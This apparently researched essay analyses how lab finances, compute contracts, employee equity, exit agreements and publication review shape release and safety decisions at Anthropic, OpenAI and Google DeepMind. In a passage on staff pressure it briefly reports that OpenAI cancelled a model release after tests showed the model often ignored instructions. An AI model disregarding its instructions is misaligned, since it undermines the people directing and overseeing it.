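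Lenders want regular payments and gain little if a lab triples in value. *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment, June 2026) described a planned debt deal of about $36 billion. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would raise the money for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would bear part of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected. These lenders would worry about anything that could stop Anthropic from paying rent, such as a long pause in sales or a disaster caused by a rushed product.

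Cloud companies also want fixed payments. Even if Anthropic doesn't use the computers, it owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, so a late data center delays payment.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years, which would bring the pattern of its income closer to that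 of its bills.

Some suppliers also invest in the labs, so they can profit from both their sales and their shares. As part of the February deal, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, according to 3DTested's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*. AWS's operating margin in the second quarter was 39.4%. If Amazon earned that on the contract, it would make about $39 billion, most of the $50 billion it invested. AI computing may well earn less than AWS's other business, and at half the margin the profit would be about $20 billion. In either case, Amazon would also keep its shares. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose both a customer and its investment.

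The clearest contract terms that reward growth are in Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Google offered up to $20 billion of further financing and can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. However, Anthropic says it has always exceeded those targets, and it had drawn none of Google's offer by the end of June. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

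The same companies compete with Anthropic and sell its models through their cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of its revenue. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they could put their own computing needs first and might learn enough about its business to compete better. The company has therefore started leasing data centers of its own, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. This makes it less dependent on rivals but adds another fixed cost.

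### A lab with a rich parent

Google DeepMind doesn't need outside investors to agree on what the lab alone is worth, because its parent, Alphabet, can pay for research out of profits from search advertising and its other businesses. Alphabet's executives also want products, particularly ones that protect search, and DeepMind's managers have to explain to them if a Gemini model is three months late. But the delay wouldn't cast doubt on whether Alphabet could pay its bills.

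Even large parent companies have limited cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If so, the group would have to borrow or use savings. The estimate doesn't separate out Alphabet, which may be better off than the others.

Alphabet also earns money when a rival lab does well. Anthropic owes it at least $121.3 billion for computing through July 2033, and Google can own up to 14.99% of Anthropic unless Google waives that limit. Alphabet is therefore partly protected financially if DeepMind falls behind. Independent labs have no such protection, which is the main reason to expect stronger financial pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic.

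### How heavy the compute commitments are

When the S-1 appeared, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equaled about twelve years of revenue. The company's November 10 filing listed total purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These obligations equal about thirteen years of revenue at the corrected figure of $17.0 billion a quarter.

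The commitments equal thirteen years of revenue, but the contracts run for up to twenty years. The company owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, then $381 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion is due from 2031 to 2045, at about $30 billion a year. Payments are therefore heaviest from 2028 to 2030. Even the first year's payments are slightly larger than annualised third-quarter revenue, so the company needs growth or savings from the start.

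Anthropic can also cancel some of this spending. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are running. From early 2027 either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave by the end of June 2027 and avoid most of the cost. SpaceXAI, which is a rival, could also cancel and take its computers back. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaks them. Without the entire SpaceXAI amount, Anthropic's commitments would still total about $780 billion, or between eleven and twelve years of revenue.

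A lab that avoids long compute contracts so that it can slow down later has to pay more for compute in the meantime. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute spending for the quarter. It said this compute cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. The short-term spending was the main reason it went from a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million to a loss.

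Growth makes the largest difference. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue. To keep that share while paying $117 billion a year, Anthropic would need revenue of about $213 billion, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. Reaching that by the middle of 2029 would take growth of about 50% a year. Revenue had grown much faster than that over the past year, to twelve times its earlier level in the third quarter, but quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company expects the slowdown to continue. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it wrote of its ability to meet the commitments.

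OpenAI's chip and data center commitments also equal about thirteen years of revenue. The commitments were more than $665 billion in July, and annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. But this is a rough estimate, because OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 77% in a year and the company hasn't published the payment dates or cancellation terms needed for a more accurate one.

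### Can a lab afford to wait?

Mowshowitz's figures suggest that these obligations still leave managers some choice about when to release models. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money in its entire history. On another reading, managers have little choice. Bills arrive on fixed dates and customers can leave at any time, so the lab has to keep releasing better models and can't hold one back for long.

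To estimate pessimistically how much time that gives Anthropic, suppose its revenue stays at its current $68 billion a year until the end of 2030 while it pays for everything it has ordered. In the third quarter its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and donation charges, was 15%, so its costs without those charges were about $14.4 billion. Nearly $10 billion of that was compute, and everything else came to about $4.4 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year.

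| Per year, with no growth | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute commitments | $71 billion | $117 billion |
| Other costs | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Revenue | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| Shortfall | $21 billion | $67 billion |

The total shortfall by the end of 2030 would be about $238 billion, which is less than the $249 billion or so from adding the $131 billion to the $117.6 billion from the IPO and the private sale. Anthropic could therefore pay its bills for more than four years without growing, even if it kept the SpaceXAI contracts. If revenue immediately fell by half instead, the money would last until about autumn 2029. These dates could easily be off by a year, because the calculation ignores taxes, interest and new contracts and assumes that the commitments fall evenly within each period.

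A six-month delay would use up only about $10 billion, or 4% of the cash, if customers stayed. But most customers pay by use, and a rival with a better model could take them within weeks. A manager deciding whether to hold back a release therefore has much more reason to worry about losing customers than about the next payment to Amazon. Shareholders would worry about losing customers too, because missing half a year of growth could take far more than $10 billion off the value of a company worth $1.3 trillion.

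Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company tries to leave a margin for slower growth by planning compute around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. It signed many of its largest contracts after that, so the rule may have changed. Still, it had to rent $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which suggests that it had ordered too little for 2026. By renting it, the company put having more compute ahead of avoiding an operating loss in the last full quarter before its IPO.

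Investors kept funding OpenAI after heavy selling of AI shares in autumn 2026, but the company had to scale back its plans. It had wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and, after the sell-off, settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, as 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI had received the first $11 billion by November 6, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the total had reached $15 billion within another week.

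A few days before its IPO, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold more shares at a higher price. The shares rose 17% on their first day, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The valuation was still below the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that press reports had suggested in October. The market fall therefore made capital more expensive for one lab and probably for both, but neither lost access to it, though a two-year slump would be a much harder test.

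In an August 2026 Epoch AI study of Anthropic's financing, Campbell Hutcheson had concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to building more computing capacity. The IPO supports that conclusion and is good evidence against the idea that labs rush because they are about to run out of cash. But Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast, and investors might be less generous to a company that had stopped releasing models. Plentiful funding could even add to the pressure to rush if it depends on continued growth.

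The case that debts and contracts force Anthropic to release quickly is weak over months and stronger over years. OpenAI probably has less room to delay releases. Its growth slowed in the first half of 2026, it had to accept less money than it wanted in November, and it now plans to list in 2027. Until then, it has to keep private investors willing to pay for its computers while building a sales record to show public investors. It will remain unclear how much cash OpenAI has, and whether its operations generate or consume cash, until it files its own S-1.

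## How pay and company shares change a researcher's choices

Investors' appetite for growth affects researchers mainly through their pay, because many of them own part of the company. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers in August 2026. Unlike these salaries, the value of equity depends on the value of the company.

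### How shares tie a researcher to a lab

Suppose a researcher joins a lab with a grant of $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the share price has quadrupled after two years, the half she has yet to receive is worth $4 million, and she loses it if she resigns or the lab fires her. The rise in share price has the same effect as an offer of $4 million to stay. Gains on this scale do happen. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, although each share rose by less than the total valuation because the company issued new shares in between.

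Even after a researcher's shares vest, they may be hard to sell while the company is private. Staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for them to sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a valuation of $500 billion. The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who may take part and how much each person may sell, so staff still depend on its goodwill. An IPO removes most of that dependence. When Anthropic first filed for one, Fortune (2026) noted that a listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares.

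Employees who keep their shares carry a lot of risk. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, warns that salary, future shares and savings can all end up depending on one employer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's market value slipped from its first-day peak towards $1 trillion within ten days of the IPO. A researcher with most of her savings in the company would lose heavily if she exposed a serious safety failure and the shares fell, even if nobody punished her.

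### The 2025 hiring contest

Meta set off a bidding war for researchers in June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab. It also began recruiting from rivals. Reporters soon published extraordinary pay figures for individual researchers, but hardly any of those figures came from a named source.

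Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, because only a few leaders could get that much and it came in several forms, not as a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, publicly denied that any of them had received $100 million for signing. Each side wanted to embarrass the other, but their accounts are fairly consistent. A few total packages probably reached $100 million, but there were probably no signing bonuses that large.

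The larger figures are rumours, though some come from careful newspapers. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years from Meta and accepted when the company doubled it. Bloomberg put Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, who had led a team building Apple's AI models, above $200 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over six years, but a Meta spokesperson called that account inaccurate. Packages like these are usually made up largely of shares that vest over several years.

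OpenAI's response reached many more people. In August 2025 Altman told research and engineering staff that some of them would receive special bonuses. The Verge reported that these ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions and vested over two years. Competition increased the amount that researchers had at stake, but it also made it easier for some of them to leave. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of elite researchers, and OpenAI reportedly stopped making new staff wait six months before any of their equity vested.

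A rising share price has probably made more people rich than these offers have. According to Fore, roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each after the company's IPO. Probably few of them negotiated close to that much when they joined.

### What scientists will pay for freedom

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern measured how much pay scientists would give up for the freedom to publish, using job offers to biologists who had recently finished their training. He compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would have skewed a comparison between different people. Companies that let scientists publish offered them roughly 20% to 25% less than companies that didn't.

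The discount suggests that employers could hire good scientists for less by letting them take part in science. But Stern's sample was small and came from a field where pay was modest. A 20% discount on a $100,000 salary costs a scientist $20,000 a year. How much this matters when the more secretive job pays $5 million a year depends on how she values freedom. If it's worth a fixed $20,000 a year to her, the lab can easily pay her enough to give it up. If it's worth a fifth of her pay, she would give up $1 million a year for it, and the lab would have to treat it as a serious part of the offer.

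Stern's study can't settle which is closer to the truth, and there are reasons to expect effects in both directions. A bigger pay gap means researchers must give up more money to take a job with more freedom, but those who are already rich can better afford to do so. The first effect should be stronger for a new PhD choosing between a university and a lab, and the second for someone who has spent five years at a lab and sold shares worth $20 million. If so, large fortunes may draw people into secretive work early in their careers and let some of them leave it later.

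The jobs also differ in what they offer besides money. Stern's biologists could do similar work at a company that allowed publication, but an AI researcher who wants to train the most capable models has to work somewhere with enough chips, usually a company with confidentiality rules. She therefore accepts secrecy partly for the sake of the research, and would face much the same choice if every employer paid the same.

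People might accept lower pay to work at a lab they consider responsible, as they might for the freedom to publish. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would work for $100,000 a year less because of its mission, the company would save $530 million a year. It would lose those savings if it abandoned the mission.

Natixis (2026), an asset manager, argues that something like this has happened, with researchers choosing Anthropic over higher pay elsewhere. It says engineers were about eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic refused to match Meta's individual offers and that many of its staff turned Meta down. But unlike Stern, neither account holds pay constant. Anthropic was hiring quickly and its shares were rising steeply, so an engineer could join for the mission and also make a lot of money.

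Amodei is reportedly worried about this. Fore, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he wouldn't be happy. But candidates know what the company wants to hear, so their answers may not be honest, and Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Counting how many people take a lower offer to work there would be a better test.

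### When speaking up is worth the cost

Consider a researcher who thinks her lab is about to release a dangerous model, and who has $4 million of unvested equity. It makes sense for her to speak publicly if:

expected good > (chance of dismissal × unvested equity) + career costs + legal costs

The expected good is the value she places on preventing the harm, multiplied by the chance that her speaking prevents it. The chance of dismissal counts only the added risk from speaking, since her employer might have fired her anyway. If that is 10%, the first cost is 0.1 × $4 million, or $400,000. She could ask herself whether she would donate $400,000 to have her warning heard. Many people who sincerely believed in a danger would hesitate, especially if they thought a colleague might speak up instead.

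That estimate changes a great deal with her circumstances:

| What she does | Chance of losing the equity | Net loss if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks alone | 10% | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Speaks alone, when a rival would replace $3 million of it | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Signs a letter with 1,000 colleagues | 0.1% | $4 million | $4,000 |
| Resigns in protest | 100% | $4 million | $4 million |

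The probabilities are only illustrative, but the comparison helps explain why public letters are common and protest resignations are rarer. It also explains why people take resignations more seriously, because few would give up so much for a concern they didn't hold. A rival's offer reduces what a researcher would lose by dissenting (second row), but only if the rival wants to hire a known critic.

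The calculation leaves out the value of the shares she already owns. Suppose she has $10 million of vested shares and her warning leads to a delay that lowers the share price by 5%. She loses $500,000, more than the expected cost of dismissal. The loss is largest when her warning works, because an ignored warning doesn't move the share price. Selling the shares first would protect her, though securities law restricts staff at a listed company from selling when they know something important that the public doesn't.

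Money can also affect a researcher's judgement before she calculates what she would lose by leaving. It's easier to decide that the safeguards are good enough when deciding otherwise could cost her hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum asks the company's staff to "pre-register" what evidence would make them leave. Staff who wrote this down would still lose the money if they left, but they would find it harder to keep changing what evidence would be enough.

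### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who leave a company normally keep their vested equity, but until May 2024 OpenAI's contracts put it at risk. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which had no end date. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If a former employee held $6 million in shares and saw a 25% chance that OpenAI would take them over a single critical interview, the expected cost of giving that interview would be $1.5 million.

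Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and Altman's signature. The documents also let the company exclude former staff from tender offers, which could have left them with shares they couldn't sell. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The company later said former staff could join tender offers on the same terms as current staff, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

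OpenAI's defence that it had never used the power is weaker than it sounds, because the threat could silence former employees without being carried out. Nobody knows how many stayed quiet because of it. But the terms lasted only about a week after they were publicised. OpenAI needed to keep hiring, and potential recruits had now read about its contracts. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs to abandon such agreements and let staff raise safety concerns with outsiders.

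### What scarce researchers can demand

A manager has good reason to give way to scarce researchers when losing them is expected to cost more than the concession. If five researchers object to a decision, and each has a 20% chance of leaving and would cost the lab $50 million to replace, the expected loss is $50 million. A $25 million concession is then worth making.

Greg Brockman faced a similar choice over a political donation. He and his wife had promised a total of $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Around the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*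 (Stan, 2026).

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe the pressure from staff. The headline of Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) attributes the reversal to fear of losing talent to Anthropic. There was also a public backlash, so staff pressure may not have been the only cause. By then the group had already spent tens of millions of dollars, and the midterm elections were only about a month away.

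Anthropic acknowledges the same vulnerability in its S-1. Nolan reports that the company warned investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they come to feel it isn't living up to its safety mission, which is why many of them joined. Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning doesn't show that departures are likely. It does mean that investors can't treat safety purely as a cost, because dropping it might drive away the people who build the models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also creates a class of employee shares that carry votes on certain limited matters.

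Researchers have also used this power in dealings with the government. Curi reports that they complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed public letters at important moments. More than 1,000 people signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, whose name refers to slowing development so that safety work can keep up. So many people signed that no lab could easily punish them.

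At Anthropic, signing was probably also safe because Amodei had published an essay in favour of industry-wide pacing (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). Many other technology executives supported it. It is less clear what staff and executives have achieved. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Wright notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to train more powerful models.

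This fits the manager's calculation. Brockman's second donation was small compared with OpenAI's budget, and it was his own money. A lab that slowed down alone could lose its customers, who might be worth far more to it than the researchers who would leave if it refused to slow down. So there is good evidence that staff can win cheap concessions, but still little evidence that they can win expensive ones. OpenAI did cancel the release of a model in September after finding that it often ignored instructions, but its own tests could explain that decision without any threat from staff.

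Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them supported him or thought the board had acted badly. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within days, and the sale later went ahead. Employees who are hard to replace can force a company to change course, but much of their wealth may depend on its growth.

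### What staff can say, and what they can share

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger was worried about future superintelligence and considered the risk from current models low. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down in response.

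Hubinger still had his job in November, so this kind of statement seems to have carried little risk of dismissal, at least for someone so senior. His estimate was also close to his boss's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and the company told investors that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". Agreeing with the chief executive about the danger is much safer than disagreeing with him about the schedule. But Hubinger took some risk by supporting a colleague who had just called the company irresponsible two months before its IPO.

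OpenAI seemed similarly tolerant until October 1, when it announced the three dismissals over sensitive information. All three had posted about AI safety in the previous weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, 2026). One had put the risk of human extinction above 10%. Another had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI said the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an AI safety group (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

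If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals had nothing to do with the posts. If the company were firing people for their opinions, it could have fired many other staff too. But colleagues can't see the evidence, and they may still decide that speaking out is more likely to get them fired than they had thought. For a researcher with $4 million in unvested shares, raising the estimated chance of dismissal from 2% to 10% increases the expected cost of speaking out from $80,000 to $400,000.

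The cases so far suggest that labs tolerate staff who voice alarming opinions much more readily than staff who share information. This is reasonable when the information would help attackers or competitors, but it also limits what outsiders can learn. An employee who says that AI might kill everyone gives them her estimate of the risk but no way to check it. Test results from an unreleased model would be far more useful to them, but sharing those would put her career at much greater risk.

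This may be why the most detailed complaints have come from people who won't give their names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe the labs can safely release their most powerful internal models, and some think training should stop. Staff with direct knowledge told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

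Anonymity makes it much easier to speak, but readers cannot judge how many people hold these views or what they have seen. The companies disputed that money would decide. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and noted that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. After the IPO, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure.

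Some researchers have concluded that it is better to work from outside the labs. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week in February 2026. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the IPO. Departures like these express an objection, but they also remove the colleagues most likely to object next time. Three former employees and two others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early staff came from the AI safety community, which could not have supplied many of the thousands hired since.

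### Does promising the money away help?

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. Each owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), so a typical stake was worth about $20 billion at the IPO price of $83. The pledge would leave each founder with about $4 billion. If a delayed release cut the share price by 10%, a founder would personally lose $400 million, compared with $2 billion without the pledge.

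A founder who plans to give away $16 billion of her $20 billion fortune may still have a strong reason to protect the share price, depending on what she wants the money for. A fall in the price that cost her $2 billion would hardly change how she lives, because the $4 billion she plans to keep can already buy almost anything. But if she cares about the causes she plans to support, the same fall would take $1.6 billion from them. If she values a dollar given as highly as a dollar kept, she has as much reason to protect the share price as if she were keeping the whole fortune. She may even find a risky release easier to justify, because more of the money will go to good causes.

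*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 filing describes the promises as voluntary and revocable, with no settled timetable or recipients. A founder can therefore change her mind until she gives the shares away. The filing shows that about 2% of Dario Amodei's shares (4.6 million of 245 million) are in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them, and he may have given in other ways that the filing doesn't show.

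A founder who gives away shares can also keep power over the company. She can donate 98% of her stake and still help decide how the founders vote their controlling share, so the pledge does little to counter any wish to run the company that builds the most powerful AI.

The pledge still has some value because it lets leaders tell staff that they don't regard personal wealth as the purpose of the company, and because breaking it would be embarrassing. Anthropic's donation-matching program may also spread the habit of giving, but it can give donors more reason to care about the share price. If the company matches each donated share with another, a donor who cares about the charity has twice as many shares to worry about until the charity sells them.

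To make her judgement independent of the share price, a founder would have to give her shares away now, to a charity that promptly sold them and invested the money elsewhere. An employee can partly reduce her dependence on the share price by selling her vested shares whenever she is allowed to. But neither donating nor selling shares would remove the influence of the $4 million she is still waiting to receive.

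## How commercial value changes what researchers study and publish

A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train a model usually wants to publish it. The paper earns her a reputation that she can take to her next job, and other people may improve the method. But her employer's rivals can start using the method the day they read the paper. Because the company bears most of the resulting loss, it can easily disagree with her about what to publish.

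### Why labs hold back valuable results

In money terms, a lab gains by publishing a result immediately if:

value of recruits, reputation and outside improvements > value of the lead per month × months until rivals find it themselves

Suppose a method gives a lab an advantage worth $20 million a month, and rivals would take six months to discover it. Publishing immediately would cost the lab $120 million, far more than the $10 million it would gain from easier recruitment. After five and a half months, the cost falls to $10 million, and from then on the lab gains more than it loses by publishing. A lab therefore often has good reason to delay a paper but much less reason to suppress it forever. If a result has no use in a product, the lab loses nothing by publishing it immediately.

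Secrecy also makes hiring more expensive, since the biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay in exchange for freedom to publish. But a lab can keep most of that saving by withholding only its most valuable papers and publishing the rest.

Equity gives a researcher little reason to keep a method secret. If she owns $13 million of shares in a company worth $1.3 trillion, she has 0.001% of it, so if publishing the method loses the company $120 million, her share of the loss is $1,200. A well-known paper could be worth far more than that to her career. Labs therefore need confidentiality contracts and reviewers who decide which papers can be published. Equity does help enforce these rules, because a researcher fired for breaking them loses any unvested shares.

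Some companies lose little by publishing. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) describes how Meta at first offered the weights of its Llama model only to approved researchers, and tried to stop them spreading when they leaked in March 2023. That July, it let anyone download the next version. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few customers to companies that used Llama. Google and OpenAI, which sell access to their models, have also released open-weight models but kept their most capable ones closed.

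### OpenAI's move away from openness

When OpenAI began in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It released the code and weights of GPT-1, its first large language model. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to spread disinformation. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model.

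In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that gave the model's test scores but left out its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, although he expected that to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

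OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 is some evidence that safety mattered, because the model had little commercial value and the company released it once the danger looked small. With later models, the possible harm and the possible profit grew together. Björkegren notes that some observers saw secrecy begin just as the models became economically useful, but concern about either safety or profit could explain that timing.

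### Stricter review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the report.

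Three former researchers said Google DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad beside others. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Google had learned that publishing its research could help competitors. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

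Former employees may remember the old rules too fondly, and joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides* reports DeepMind's reply that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. But a lab that mainly wanted to protect a temporary lead would choose a fixed embargo like this one. Six months is also long in a field where open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

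DeepMind tightened its rules even though its parent company could fund it without outside capital. Mora notes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that Google had made DeepMind part of a larger division in April 2023. That division had a product to defend against ChatGPT. Competition for customers therefore seems to be enough to make a lab more secretive, even when it has no investors of its own to satisfy.

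### What DeepMind's staff can say after they leave

Besides reviewing publications, a lab can use contracts to restrict the opinions its researchers express. Many DeepMind employees signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise Google even after they leave. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that researchers had petitioned their managers to remove it so they could speak publicly about AI's risks (The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

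The clause had attracted little attention until two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work. British colleagues then checked their contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One of them argued that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

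Google said it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It removed the clause from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that an executive then gave British staff the same assurance. Former employees have to trust that assurance for the rest of their lives, even under managers who never gave it.

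Breese interviewed Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who left over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the US military. Liguori had been ready to lose her job, but the prospect of Google suing her frightened her much more. She spoke out before she knew that Google wouldn't enforce the clause. She was criticising profitable contracts rather than the safety of Google's models, but the clause covered both.

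Even if Google deleted the clause from every contract, its confidentiality rules would still apply, so a former researcher could voice a concern but might be unable to publish the test results that support it.

### What the counts of papers show

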